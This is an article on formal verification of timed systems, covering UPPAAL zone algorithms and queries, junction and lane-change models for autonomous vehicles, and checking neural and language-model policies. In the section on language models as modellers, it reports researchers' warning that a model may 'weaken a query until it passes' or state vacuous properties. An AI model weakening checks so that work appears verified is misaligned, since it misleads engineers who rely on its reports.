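According to Bouyer and colleagues, delay and the reset of one clock each take time proportional to the number of clocks, while applying a single bound and testing inclusion each take time proportional to the square of that number. A mistake in any of these operations could make a checker approve a faulty model. *Difference Bound Matrices* (Wimmer and Lammich, 2024) gives machine-checked proofs that the operations are correct.

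We can derive the junction zone by hand. Suppose V has stopped and nobody has crossed yet. Then 0 ≤ x ≤ 5, and y ≥ x because only x has been reset. When the pedestrian steps out, the reset sets y to 0, so x − y can be anything from 0 to 5. The delay removes the upper bounds on x and y, and the invariants of Stopped and Crossing then impose x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 4.

### The search and how it ends

A symbolic state consists of the current locations, the values of the shared variables and a zone. To find out whether a target is reachable, the checker works through a list of them:

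1. Put the initial symbolic state on the list.
2. Take a symbolic state off the list. If it contains a target state, answer "reachable" and stop.
3. If an earlier zone with the same locations and variables includes this one, discard it.
4. Otherwise store it. For each outgoing edge, apply the guard, the resets, the delay and the invariants, and put the result on the list unless the zone is empty.
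5. Go back to step 2. If the list is empty, answer "unreachable".

In the junction network, the inclusion test in step 3 is enough to end the search. After V has entered, nothing resets x, but pedestrians keep resetting y. During the first crossing after the entry, x − y is at least 2, and because each crossing takes at least 1 unit, it is at least 3 during the next. The second zone lies inside the first, so the checker discards the second.

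Other automata produce new zones forever. Bengtsson and Yi give an example with a loop that resets x every 10 units while y runs on, and an exit that requires y ≥ 20. The difference y − x is 0 on arrival in the loop, then 10, 20, 30 and so on, and none of these zones includes another. Extrapolation prevents this by discarding detail above the ceilings. Since no condition compares y with anything above 20, the tool replaces y − x = 30 with y − x > 20. It does the same for every larger difference, so each later zone matches one it has already stored.

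Extrapolation enlarges zones, so it can add clock values that no run produces. Bouyer and colleagues report that this never makes an unreachable location look reachable if every guard compares a single clock with a constant, as in the junction network. The guarantee fails for guards on differences between clocks, such as x − y ≥ 1, which a modeller might use to express "the pedestrian stepped out at least a second after the vehicle stopped". Bouyer and colleagues describe a four-clock automaton with such guards on which every extrapolation of this kind gives a wrong answer. TChecker, a newer open-source tool, keeps zones exact. It discards a zone if, for every state in it, a stored zone has a state that can match all its future steps. This also works with guards on differences, but the comparison is then much harder in the worst case.

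### The timelock at the junction

The same matrices expose a fault in the junction network. The pedestrian can leave the crossing only when y ≥ 1. Applying this guard to the zone in which V is Stopped and P is Crossing gives:

| | 0 | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **x** | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **y** | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The bound on x − y has fallen from 5 to 4 because x ≤ 5 and y ≥ 1 imply x − y ≤ 4. Waiting cannot reduce x − y, so if a pedestrian steps out more than 4 units after V stopped, the edge back to Away can never open in time.

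Suppose the pedestrian steps out at x = 4.5. At x = 5, y is only 0.5, so the pedestrian cannot leave yet. V may not wait any longer because it has reached its deadline for entering, and it may not enter because it must give way. No edge is available and time cannot pass, which is a timelock.

The vehicle's deadline also affects earlier crossings, but less visibly. If a pedestrian steps out at x = 3, y is 2 when x reaches 5. Time cannot pass at that point, but the edge back to Away is enabled, so the run can continue if the pedestrian finishes at once. The pedestrian's automaton allows a crossing to take up to 4 units, but no run contains a crossing that starts at x = 3 and takes longer than 2. The network excludes the slowest crossings whenever the pedestrian steps out more than 1 unit after the stop, and a search for timelocks does not reveal this.

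Removing the invariant x ≤ 5 cures both problems, but V may then wait forever, because nothing forces it to enter.

A better repair makes V enter as soon as it can. UPPAAL has urgent channels, which stop time from passing while an edge that uses them is available. V could leave Stopped at exactly x = 2 for a new location, Ready, and go from Ready to Entering on an urgent edge with the guard "free". Pedestrians could still follow each other without a gap and keep V waiting, so P must also stay in Away for at least 1 unit between crossings. With both changes, V always enters. In the worst case, a pedestrian steps out at x = 2, just before V moves, and takes 4 units to cross, so V enters at x = 6. No vehicle could therefore always meet the deadline of 5 with these pedestrians.

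### UPPAAL's query language

An UPPAAL query specifies whether a property must hold on all runs (A) or at least one (E), and in all states along a run ([]) or at least one (<>). The main forms are E<> p for reachability, A[] p for safety, A<> p for "p eventually happens on every run", and p --> q for "whenever p holds, q follows". The table gives the answers for three versions of the junction network: the original with its deadline, one without a deadline, and one with urgent entry and a gap between pedestrians.

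| Query | Deadline of 5 | No deadline | Urgent entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| E<> V.Entered | true | true | true |
| A[] not (V.Entering and P.Crossing) | true | true | true |
| A[] not (V.Entered and P.Crossing) | false | false | false |
| A[] (V.Stopped imply V.Entered) | false | false | false |
| V.Stopped --> V.Entered | false | false | true |
| A[] not deadlock | false | true | true |

"Never Entering while Crossing" holds because of the guard on entry and the committed location. "Never Entered while Crossing" fails even though V does nothing wrong. V enters an empty junction at x = 3 and is still in Entered when a pedestrian steps out a second later.

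The query with "imply" tests both locations at the same instant, so it is false in all three versions. UPPAAL counts a run as complete if it gets stuck or if it stays in a location forever. The leads-to query therefore fails on the original network because of the timelock, and on the version without a deadline because V may never move.

In UPPAAL, a state is deadlocked if no edge is available now or after any delay. The original network is deadlocked from the moment a pedestrian steps out at x = 4.5, half a unit before time stops. The test applies to the whole network, so a vehicle that waits forever while pedestrians keep crossing is not deadlocked. Deadlock is also broader than timelock because it includes states where all the automata have finished and time can pass freely.

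UPPAAL does not allow nested path formulas, except through its built-in leads-to operator, which is equivalent to A[] (p imply A<> q). An engineer might also want to check that V never loses the chance to enter, written as A[] (V.Stopped imply E<> V.Entered). This formula is true for the version without a deadline and false for the original, but UPPAAL cannot check it. *UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a study in which the language model Claude builds and checks models through UPPAAL, reports that the current version of UPPAAL still has this restriction.

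### The cost of more clocks and more road users

Alur and Dill proved that reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. In the proof, they built a timed automaton that simulates a computer with n memory cells, using two clocks per cell and one more to keep time. The problem is still PSPACE-complete if clocks take only whole-number values, so real-valued time isn't what makes it hard.

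Bouyer and colleagues find that good extrapolation or simulation usually leaves few zones per combination of process locations, and that the main bottleneck is the number of combinations. At the junction, V has four locations and P has two, so there are at most 8 combinations. Each further pedestrian doubles that maximum.

Checkers for untimed systems reduce this growth by exploring independent steps in only one order. Clocks interfere with this method because the two orders lead to different zones, and the checker has to explore both. For example, pedestrian 1's clock is at least as large as pedestrian 2's if pedestrian 1 steps out first, and no larger if pedestrian 2 does.

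Symmetry helps more when the processes are interchangeable. Dolog and colleagues describe a conveyor belt that sorts red and black boxes. With five black boxes declared one by one, UPPAAL exceeded its time limit. When they declared the boxes interchangeable, the check took 3 seconds. It stored 20,160 states for five black and three red boxes, and 69,745 for eight black and three red. They also had to replace a function that always picked the first free timer, because it put the timers in a fixed order and broke the symmetry. The same method would suit pedestrians who differ only in name.

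Leads-to queries take more computation than safety queries. A violation can be an endless loop, and if the checker discarded every zone that lies inside another, it could join separate runs into a loop that no single run follows. The basic method therefore discards a zone only if it equals a stored one, which leaves many more zones to explore. If an exhaustive search takes too long, UPPAAL can estimate probabilities from simulated runs instead.

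### Observer automata

An extra automaton, called an observer, can often express a rule that the query language can't. It follows the network and records what has happened. An observer for "V enters within 6 units of stopping" needs a clock z and three locations, Idle, Pending and Late. When V stops, the observer moves from Idle to Pending and resets z. When V enters, the observer returns to Idle. An edge with the guard z > 6 leads from Pending to Late, and the query is A[] not Observer.Late. The guard permits the move to Late but doesn't force it. Because the checker explores all runs, if V is late in any of them, it finds a run in which the observer takes that edge.

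The observer must not change the behavior it observes. If V signals its moves on a broadcast channel, V can proceed whether or not another automaton is ready to receive the signal. The observer should also have no invariants, because they would limit how long the whole network can wait.

This query fails on the version without a deadline and holds on the one with urgent entry. It also holds on the original network, because time stops there before z can pass 6. A timelock can hide a violation this way, so it makes sense to run the deadlock query first.

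Observers can also check rules about the past. Suppose V may enter only if nobody has been on the crossing for the last time unit. The observer resets z whenever a pedestrian reaches the other side, and the query is A[] (V.Entering imply Observer.z >= 1). The original network fails this test because V can enter at the instant the pedestrian leaves.

### From MITL to timed automata

Hand-written observers can contain mistakes, so researchers have built tools that generate observers from formulas. These tools usually take formulas in metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which is MTL without single-instant intervals such as "exactly 5 units later". The tool translates the negation of the rule into timed automata and runs them alongside the model. Any run that both the model and the automata accept is a counterexample.

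The difficult part is keeping track of several obligations at once. For "every request gets a reply within 5 units", one clock is enough, because the oldest unanswered request has the earliest deadline and a single reply settles all of them. If the reply must come between 10 and 20 units after each request, one reply may be too late for the first request and too early for the second. *MightyPPL* (Ho, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) merges overlapping obligations and assigns each merged obligation to its own small automaton. Its output works in both UPPAAL and TChecker.

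In *TEMPORA*, Akshay, Contractor and colleagues (2025) translate MITL into a richer type of automaton. On 72 test formulas, their tool was faster than the older translator MightyL in every case for finite runs and in all but two for infinite runs. The richer automaton may help because, according to *Model-checking real-time systems* (2025), converting such automata into ordinary timed automata adds many control states, which zone algorithms handle poorly.

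Rules about the past are easier to translate because they depend only on events the automaton has already read. Akshay and colleagues give a fast translation for formulas in which future operators appear only outside past operators. The German stop-sign rule fits this pattern if its condition is written as "at some earlier moment, the vehicle had been standing at the line for 3 seconds".

Both tools evaluate formulas only at events, the moments when an automaton takes an edge. Suppose V stops on an empty road and nothing else happens until it enters the crossing 2 time units later. By the definition that Ho and colleagues use, "the crossing is free at some moment within the next 1 unit" is false at the stop, although the crossing is free throughout, because no event occurs in that time. To avoid this, the modeller has to add an event or reword the rule.

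### The limits of full MTL

Model checking MITL is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Its complexity ranges from PSPACE-complete to the harder EXPSPACE-complete, depending on the intervals. Full MTL is undecidable over infinite runs. Its formulas can require an event exactly 1 time unit after another, which lets them force each stretch of a run to copy the previous one with prescribed changes. Such formulas can describe any computer program step by step, so a general algorithm for MTL could also decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do. If runs are finite and formulas use only future operators, the problem is decidable, but the running time can grow so fast that the result has little practical use.

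Traffic rules rarely need exact times, since MITL can express both "within 5 seconds" and "for at least 3 seconds". An engineer who does need "exactly 5 seconds ago" can replace it with a short interval, such as 4.9 to 5.1 seconds, but a shorter interval can require more clocks. In the translation by Akshay and colleagues, the number of clocks for a past interval from a to b grows with a/(b − a), which is 1 for an interval from 5 to 10 seconds and 24.5 for one from 4.9 to 5.1.

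## What the road-junction studies modelled and proved

Alves and colleagues checked their vehicle against rules 170, 171 and 172 twice. They first built a network of timed automata and tested 18 properties of it in UPPAAL. They then wrote a separate program for the vehicle's decisions and tested 12 properties of it with another model checker. All 30 properties held, but only a few of them are about whether the vehicle obeys a rule.

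### The five automata

| Automaton | What it represents | Messages it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The stages of an approach: away, at the junction, watching, waiting, checking for a gap, entered | approach, watching, try again, away |
| Junction | The surroundings, and the hub for all messages | stop, stop and give way, busy, free, should wait, enter |
| Road user | Someone who is either crossing or away | crossing, away |
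| Safe gap | Whether a gap exists | gap, no gap |
| Sign | A stop sign alone, or with a give-way sign | which signs are present |

The vehicle announces its approach, and the junction automaton replies with the signs it has received from the sign automaton. The vehicle's clock x then starts, and the vehicle watches for road users. If someone is crossing, the junction sends "busy", and the vehicle waits before trying again. Otherwise, the junction sends "free" and checks the gap automaton. If there is a gap, the junction sends "enter" and the vehicle enters; if not, the vehicle goes back to waiting.

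A shared variable counts the road users on the crossing, and the junction can send "free" only when the count is zero. Without the count, one road user's "away" message could release the vehicle while another was still crossing.

The junction automaton therefore makes the decision that the Highway Code assigns to the driver. The vehicle waits for a message from the junction instead of judging gaps or looking for pedestrians itself. This message is always correct in the model, but real junctions don't send one.

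Alves and colleagues based the time limits on a rough count of the driver's glances. A driver looks in two directions at a T-junction and three at a crossroads, but one look can show that the junction is busy, so the "busy" result can come after 1 time unit. They allowed one or two further units for actions such as moving off. They don't say how long a unit is in seconds.

### What the 18 UPPAAL properties test

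| Properties | Requirement |
|---|---|
| p1 | The network never deadlocks |
| p2, p4 | When one automaton reaches a certain stage, the other is at the matching stage |
| p3, p5 | The vehicle eventually watches once the junction is waiting for it, and eventually enters once the junction permits it |
| p6 to p9 | The clock x is at least 2 on entry, 0 to 3 while watching, 1 to 5 while waiting, and 2 to 4 while checking for a gap |
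| p10, p13, p16 | While the vehicle watches, a road user is either crossing or away |
| p11, p14, p17 | While a road user is crossing, the junction automaton is in one of five named locations |
| p12, p15, p18 | While a road user is crossing, the vehicle is not in its "entered" location |

Each of the last three rows contains separate versions for one, two and three road users. No check took longer than 0.01 seconds or used more than about 50 megabytes of memory.

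Alves and colleagues describe p6 to p9 as checks of the time constraints they had put into the vehicle's automaton. Such checks can catch mistakes such as a clock the modeller forgot to reset. Alves and colleagues also conclude that the limits proved reasonable and could become recommendations for a digital highway code. That doesn't follow, because if they had let the vehicle wait for up to 50 units and written 50 in the property, the property would still have held.

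Property p10 is weaker still. If the road user's automaton has only two locations, "crossing" and "away", p10 is true in every state, whatever the vehicle does. The versions for more than one road user join the cases with "or", so they hold if just one road user meets the condition.

Only p12, p15 and p18 test whether the vehicle gives way. None of the 18 properties requires a safe gap on entry, although rule 170 requires one and the automata contain one. None requires the vehicle to stand still behind the line, as rule 171 does. Both sign messages lead the vehicle to the same watching location, so the UPPAAL vehicle behaves the same way under rules 171 and 172. No property requires an arriving vehicle to enter eventually, so a vehicle could keep trying forever without violating any of them.

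### Whether a pedestrian can step out late

Property p12 forbids any state in which a road user is crossing and the vehicle has entered. The small junction network violates the same requirement because a pedestrian can step out after the vehicle has entered. So if p12 holds in the model of Alves and colleagues, road users there must be unable to start crossing once the vehicle has entered.

Two of the verified properties imply that the restriction begins even earlier. Under p4, the junction automaton is in one of three gap-related locations whenever the vehicle is checking for a gap. Under p11, it is in one of five other locations, which concern watching and waiting, whenever a road user is crossing. Since an automaton can be in only one location at a time, no road user is ever crossing while the vehicle checks for a gap.

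The likely cause is the way the automata communicate. A road user sends "crossing" to the junction automaton over a channel, and on an ordinary UPPAAL channel the sender can't move until the receiver is ready. The junction automaton is ready only while it is checking for road users. Pedestrians in the model therefore stand still from the moment the junction is declared free until the vehicle has gone.

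This restriction leaves out the hard case for rule 170, in which the driver sees a clear road and begins to judge the traffic, and then someone steps out. The rule requires the driver to give way, but this situation never arises in the model. The restriction is more defensible after entry, since a driver who entered on a clear road has done nothing wrong. A separate location for the moment of entry, like Entering in the small network, would make the restriction unnecessary.

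Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process*, propose a way to find such hidden assumptions. They note that proofs usually cover one property at a time and often rest on assumptions that only outside evidence can validate. They would run simulations at the limits of those assumptions. One of their checks for rule 170 is whether a pedestrian is in the road immediately in front of the car as it crosses the end line of a side road. A simulated pedestrian who steps out late would test the case that the automata exclude.

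### The agent program

For the second round of checks, Alves and colleagues wrote the vehicle's decisions in Gwendolen, a language for programming agents with beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored fact, such as "there is no road user at this spot". A plan has a trigger, a condition on beliefs and a list of actions. They modelled the surroundings as a grid of nine spots. A random generator sets which sign is present, whether a road user is there and whether a gap exists. The model checker AJPF, an extension of a checker for Java programs, explores the possible outcomes.

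Each of the 12 properties took 6 to 10 seconds to check, over the same 703 states. The scenario had three road users, one of them at a spot the vehicle could drive into. One property requires that whenever the agent enters, it believes there is a safe gap and no road user, which covers the condition missing from the UPPAAL properties.

These properties partly restate the program, because the plan for entering already has "no road user" as its condition. They can still expose mistakes. After a wait, for example, the agent must delete its belief that the junction is busy. If the programmer had left out the line that does this, the property "never enter while believing the junction is busy" would fail. Most of the properties concern beliefs and none concerns the road itself, so an agent that misses a pedestrian and drives on still satisfies "never enter while believing that a road user is there".

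Alves and colleagues use a table to match each location and channel of the vehicle's automaton to a belief, perception or action in the program. For instance, "busy" corresponds to perceiving a road user and adding the belief that the junction is busy. The sign, road-user and gap automata correspond to the random generator. The clocks have no counterpart because the program has no measure of time, so UPPAAL's result that the vehicle waits at most 5 units doesn't apply to the program.

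The table is also only a description, and doesn't prove that the program behaves like the automaton. Alves and colleagues deliberately keep the two checks independent so that a developer could write the program in another language. They accept that they can't verify the system as a whole. They contrast this with an earlier study of vehicle platoons by Kamali and others, which used the same tools but combined the two sets of results to draw conclusions about the platoon.

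They call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge its other limits. The model has one vehicle and leaves out speed, trajectory and collision avoidance. They kept the grid small because model checking scales poorly with grid size, and they covered only three of the 14 junction rules.

### Vacuous properties and deliberately broken models

A property is vacuous if it holds for a reason unrelated to what it was meant to test, usually because its condition never arises. Two of the 12 program properties appear to be vacuous. One has the form "if the agent believes that there is a sign and that it has stopped, then it always has the goal of entering under rules 170 and 171". The condition stands outside "always", as in the printed formula for rule 171, so it applies only to the first state of a run. The agent adds the belief "stopped" only after it has read the sign, so the condition is false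 at the start and the property holds whatever happens afterwards.

The property would be false with an "always" in front, because at a give-way sign the agent also adds the belief "stopped" but adopts the goal for rules 170 and 172 instead. That failure would have been informative to a modeller who expected the original property to hold for the stated reason.

Before trusting "whenever p, then q", the modeller can run a reachability query to check that some reachable state satisfies p. This can catch the simplest cases, where the property holds only because p never occurs. A stronger check is to break the model on purpose and see whether the property fails. Dolog and colleagues require this before trusting any property. In their conveyor-belt case, the sorting properties held when every black box had its own timer. When they cut the number of timers to one, UPPAAL reported that all the properties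 were violated.

The same test works on the small junction network, where V's guard on entry is "x ≥ 2 and free":

| Model | Never Entering while Crossing | x ≥ 2 whenever Entering | Never Entered while Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | true | true | false |
| V's guard without "free" | false | true | false |
| V's guard without x ≥ 2 | true | false | false |
| Pedestrian may step out only while V is Stopped | true | true | true |
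| Restricted pedestrian, and V's guard without "free" | false | true | false |

Removing "free" from the guard breaks the first property and removing x ≥ 2 breaks the second, so each property tests the part of the guard it should. In the fourth row, the vehicle is unchanged, but the third property becomes true because the pedestrian can do less. A very similar restriction makes p12 hold.

The last row shows a limit of the remedy. With the restricted pedestrian, the third property fails as soon as someone breaks the vehicle's guard, so it passes the test and isn't vacuous. But it still doesn't cover pedestrians who step out late. To find that gap, the modeller has to keep the vehicle's model unchanged and allow the surroundings more behaviours.

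A safety property can also hold because the system does nothing useful. For example, a vehicle that never enters a junction satisfies p12. Dolog and colleagues found a similar problem when they used UPPAAL to train a controller to keep the water in a storm-water pond high without overflowing. The pond overflowed about as rarely under a controller that acted at random, but only because that controller left it nearly empty, at 0.22 metres on average compared with 1.32 under the trained one.

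### Automata derived from the rules

Alves and Schwammberger later proposed a more systematic way to turn the text of a traffic rule into a timed automaton. They first draw a flow diagram showing the order of the rule's actions and decisions, then add clocks and spatial formulas to it.

The automaton for rule 170 has four locations: away from the junction, at the junction, deciding about the gap, and on the junction. The vehicle can reach the deciding location only if there is no pedestrian on the road ahead and no potential collision. The edge onto the junction requires both conditions again, plus a safe gap. If any of the three fails, the vehicle goes back and restarts its checks.

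This corrects two weaknesses of the earlier model. The vehicle now makes the decision itself, and it checks for pedestrians again as it enters, so it would stop for someone who steps out during the gap check. Other parts are unfinished. The time limits t₁ and t₂ have no values. The automaton for rule 171 requires the vehicle to detect the stop sign and the white line, but leaves stopping abstract. Alves and Schwammberger present the work as a research preview and have yet to model the agents and surroundings, so they have no verification results to compare with those from 2021.

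### Lane-change and crossing controllers

Timed automata have produced more informative results where several vehicles compete for the same space. *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (Schwammberger, 2018) tested an existing lane-change protocol on three cars and four lanes. A car first claims space in the next lane, much as a driver sets an indicator. If the claim overlaps another car's claim or reservation, the car withdraws its claim. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation and changes lanes.

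In the model, cars A and B are almost level, with one free lane between them that both try to enter. Car E is far enough away to change lanes at any time. UPPAAL confirmed in under 4 seconds that no two reservations ever overlap, which had previously been proved only by hand. It also found no deadlocks.

The protocol nevertheless failed a basic liveness test, which required at least one car to eventually change lanes in every run. In the counterexample, A and B endlessly claim the middle lane and withdraw their claims without any time passing, so E never gets a turn. Schwammberger solved this by making each claim last for a fixed time.

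After that repair E always succeeded, but A and B could still block each other forever. Schwammberger added a location in which a car waits between 1 and 4 time units after a failed claim, and UPPAAL then verified that A and B also succeed. Fairness remains an open question, because one of them may still get the lane far more often than the other.

These checks took much longer than those at the junction. With a fourth car, one liveness query took 1,025 seconds instead of 2.7, and with a fifth it didn't finish within a day. Each extra lane added only about 50 milliseconds. All cars drive at the same constant speed, so rear-end collisions can't occur in the model.

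A 2021 overview by Schwammberger applies a similar approach to controllers for crossing an intersection. It uses a mathematical proof to show that the controllers prevent collisions, and UPPAAL to check that cars eventually cross and that none jumps the queue.

### An industrial behaviour planner

*Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (König, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2024) narrowed the gap between model and software by extracting the model from the code of a behaviour planner, which chooses manoeuvres such as lane changes. Bosch and the Volkswagen subsidiary Cariad were developing the planner for motorway driving. The researchers' tools translate more than 1,000 lines of its C++ code into the input language of the model checker nuXmv, and generate a new model when the developers change the code.

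The model advances time in one-second steps instead of using clocks. In each step, every other car chooses an acceleration between −8 and 6 metres per second squared. The other cars can also change lanes or abandon a lane change halfway. They can drive very aggressively, but the planner's car can always avoid a crash if it stays in its lane and brakes at once. The property to check is that the planner's car never hits a vehicle in front of it.

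nuXmv found two ways to crash:

- The planner tracked only the nearest car ahead in each lane. When that car accelerated and moved out of the lane, the planner accelerated too, although a car further ahead was braking hard.
- The planner looked only one lane to the side. It decided to move into an empty middle lane, waited two seconds, and then moved over just as a car from the far lane arrived in the same place.

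König and colleagues confirmed both crashes by replaying them in a simulator with the full driving software. They think ordinary testing could have found the same faults, but with considerably more effort.

A bounded search looks for violations in runs up to a certain length and can't prove that none exist. An unbounded search can do both, but it takes much longer:

| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
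|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 minute or less | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 1 minute or less | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | about 2 minutes or less | 16.6 hours |
| 4 | about 2 minutes or less | 5.7 days |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | not reported |

The averages leave out runs that König and colleagues had to abort, some after weeks. The averages also come from versions of the planner that contained a fault, so even the unbounded searches were expected to end in a counterexample. The safety proof that König and colleagues report is for a simplified planner of about 100 lines, with both faults repaired.

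König and colleagues treat a counterexample as stronger evidence than a proof. Engineers can replay a counterexample in the real software and discard it if it was an artefact of the model. A proof can't be replayed, and König and colleagues say it is unclear what one means for the real car. They therefore make the surroundings harsher than real traffic, so that the model has too many crashes rather than too few. The junction model of Alves and colleagues errs towards too few, because its pedestrians do less than real ones, and all its results are proofs.

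The method doesn't extend to most planners that use machine learning. König and colleagues could in principle feed a neural network's C++ code into their tools, but they considered this infeasible because of running time and numerical instability.

### Language models as modellers

Building a good model takes expertise, but a language model can now do much of the modelling. In UPPAAi, a system Dolog and colleagues described in October 2026, the user makes a request, Claude edits the model and writes the queries, and UPPAAL checks them.

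One of their seven cases started from a faulty model of lane changes that draws on the same 2011 work as Schwammberger's controller. The model allowed two cars to collide, and the researchers had failed to repair it in several half-hour attempts. Claude found, explained and fixed two bugs in a single session with 12 prompts. It also shortened the lanes from 700 units to 120 to make the state space small enough to search. The evidence for the full model, which has more lanes and cars, is only statistical because it comes from simulated runs.

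Checking with UPPAAL also showed that some of Claude's predictions were wrong. Fischer's protocol uses timing to stop two processes from entering a critical section together. Claude expected that removing an invariant would let both in, but a guard on an edge still kept them apart, although the protocol could now deadlock. In a model of network schedules, Claude predicted that messages would miss their deadline with probability 1/64. Simulation estimated the probability at between 0.027 and 0.038, and an exhaustive check then found a second failing case, which makes it 2/64.

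In both examples the model was sound and Claude was wrong about the model's behaviour. A model checker can detect that kind of mistake, but not a mistake in the model itself. The network study shows how much can depend on how a system is modelled. A schedule tolerated deviations of up to 2 units when clock errors were modelled one way, but failed even with perfect clocks when they were modelled another way.

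Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model may confidently build the wrong abstraction, state a vacuous property, or "weaken a query until it passes". All three errors end in a positive verdict from UPPAAL. Besides testing on broken models, they guard against this by letting the user see, edit and undo each change in the UPPAAL editor. They leave it to an expert in the field to judge whether the model resembles the real system. They describe their conclusions as judgements rather than measurements because each case was a single session.

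## Checking a learned policy inside a finite model

A model checker can check a neural network's policy without a translation of the network's code, which König and colleagues considered infeasible for their checker. A program can run the network in every state the vehicle can reach and use the outputs to build the induced model, in which the policy makes every choice left to the agent. This works for any type of network, because the program uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

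### Building the model one state at a time

The method starts from an environment model, usually a Markov decision process. This is a finite model that gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state. COOL-MC, a tool that Gross and three co-authors released in 2022, combines such a model with a trained policy in these steps:

1. Take a state that still needs exploring, beginning with the initial state.
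2. Skip it if the program has already stored it, or if it can no longer affect the formula.
3. Otherwise store it and label it with the atomic propositions that are true in it.
4. Compute the observation, run the network on it, and add only the successors that are possible under the chosen action.
5. When no states are left to explore, pass the finished model and the formula to a model checker.

COOL-MC uses Storm, a checker for probabilistic models, for the last step. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes Storm as fast and easy to combine with Python programs.

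A very simple policy for the vehicle V at the junction can serve as an example. In the location Stopped, it computes

x − 4p − 1.8

and enters if the result is positive. Here x is the time since V stopped, and p is the score from a pedestrian detector, which is 1 if someone is on the crossing and 0 otherwise. The environment model advances half a time unit per step, and the policy decides at every step.

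At x = 0 with an empty crossing, the result is −1.8, so V waits. By x = 0.5 a pedestrian may or may not have stepped out, so the procedure adds two successors, and V waits in both. At x = 2.0 with an empty crossing, the result is 0.2, so V enters. The procedure adds that move and leaves out the states in which V would have kept waiting. If a pedestrian is on the crossing at x = 2.0, the result is −3.8, so V waits and the search continues from that state.

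The search finds a fault. A pedestrian who steps out at x = 2.0 and takes the full 4 units is still on the crossing at x = 6.0. The result is 6 − 4 − 1.8 = 0.2, so V drives off with the pedestrian in front of it. An exhaustive search of the model always finds this fault, but test drives could easily miss it because it requires the slowest possible pedestrian at one particular step.

### The induced Markov chain

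If the environment model gives probabilities for the pedestrian's moves, the finished model is a Markov chain, which has probabilities but no choices. Storm can then compute the exact probabilities needed to check formulas in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), such as "the probability of a collision within 200 steps is below 5%".

The timed automata specify which moves the pedestrian can make, but not how likely each move is. This makes little difference for a rule that V must never break, because in a finite chain the probability of a violation is above zero exactly when some sequence of possible steps leads to one. The probabilities matter only for questions about how often something happens.

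The chain contains only the states that the policy can reach, with one action in each. It also depends on the formula, because the search stops at any state where the outcome is settled. In Gross's bridge-maintenance study, the chain for "some bridge fails" has 27,856 states. The chain for "some bridge reaches poor condition" has 5,174, because that search can stop much earlier in a bridge's decline.

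### Results from COOL-MC

The table compares the full models with the induced chains in four studies. The first three date from 2026 and the last from 2022.

| Task | Full model: states (transitions) | Induced chain: states (transitions) | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining three bridges | 156,579 (50.9 million) | 27,856 (227,468) | A bridge fails within 20 years | 3.55% |
| Ordering blood platelets | 1,684,220 (20.4 million) | 5,209 (41,987) | Stock runs out within 200 steps | 2.9% |
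| Treating sepsis | 717 (112,821) | 717 (35,045) | The patient survives | 87.5% |
| Avoiding two obstacles on an 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 (212 million) | 1,771,561 (52.4 million) | Expected steps until a collision | 546 |

The reduction varies widely. The platelet policy reaches 0.3% of the states in the full model. The sepsis policy reaches every state in its model, because the model begins by drawing a patient at random from the whole range of conditions. Its only reduction is in transitions, from dropping the other 24 actions. The reduction on the grid is also mostly in transitions.

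Four properties of the bridge policy each took between 6.5 and 56.6 seconds to check. On the 11 × 11 grid, building the chain took 3,909 seconds and checking it took 314, on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. For a 12 × 12 grid, the program built a chain of nearly 3 million states in under two hours, but Storm failed to check it. At that size, running the network a few million times takes longer than the model checking, but memory limits how large a chain can be checked.

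In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a smaller study from 2025, Gross and Spieker verified that a taxi policy is certain to complete its first and second jobs. The two properties involved 12 and 206 states, respectively. When they disabled the inputs for the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs, the probability of completing the second job fell to 0.25, the same as guessing among the four possible destinations.

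For all three 2026 tasks, Storm could also analyse the full model and compute the best result any policy could achieve. The best bridge policy never lets a bridge fail, and the best platelet policy runs out of stock with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. The learned policies fell far short of the optimum, except in the sepsis study, where the policy began as a copy of the optimal one and matched its survival rate. Gross argues, plausibly, that the induced chain remains manageable for longer than the full model as models grow. The only example among these studies is the 10 × 10 grid, where Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could check the chain.

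### Testing what a policy relies on

Because the program controls what the network receives, it can also change an input and repeat the check. Gross gave the bridge policy a false date, so that it always acted as if it were in the last four years of the 20-year plan. The probability of a failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. Gross concludes that the policy had learned to save on maintenance near the end because failures after year 20 were not penalized in training. A check with the true date does not reveal this. Repeated checks can be slow. When Gross instead fixed the policy's position in the four-year budget cycle, each check took between 30 and 42 minutes.

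A policy can also perform well in the model while relying on the wrong input. According to *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states for the policy with the optimal survival rate. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. This strategy works in the model but could fail for patients whose earlier treatment followed a different pattern.

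PCTL can also show how a failure happens. In the platelet study, the total probability of running out is 2.9%, and the probability of running out without first dropping below five units is 1.5%. Staff would therefore get no warning from low stock in about half of the shortages.

### Language models as policies

The same procedure also works when a language model makes the decisions. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turned each state into a written prompt and read the action from the model's reply. They fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. The verdict therefore holds for that seed, and a deployed model that samples its replies at random could act differently.

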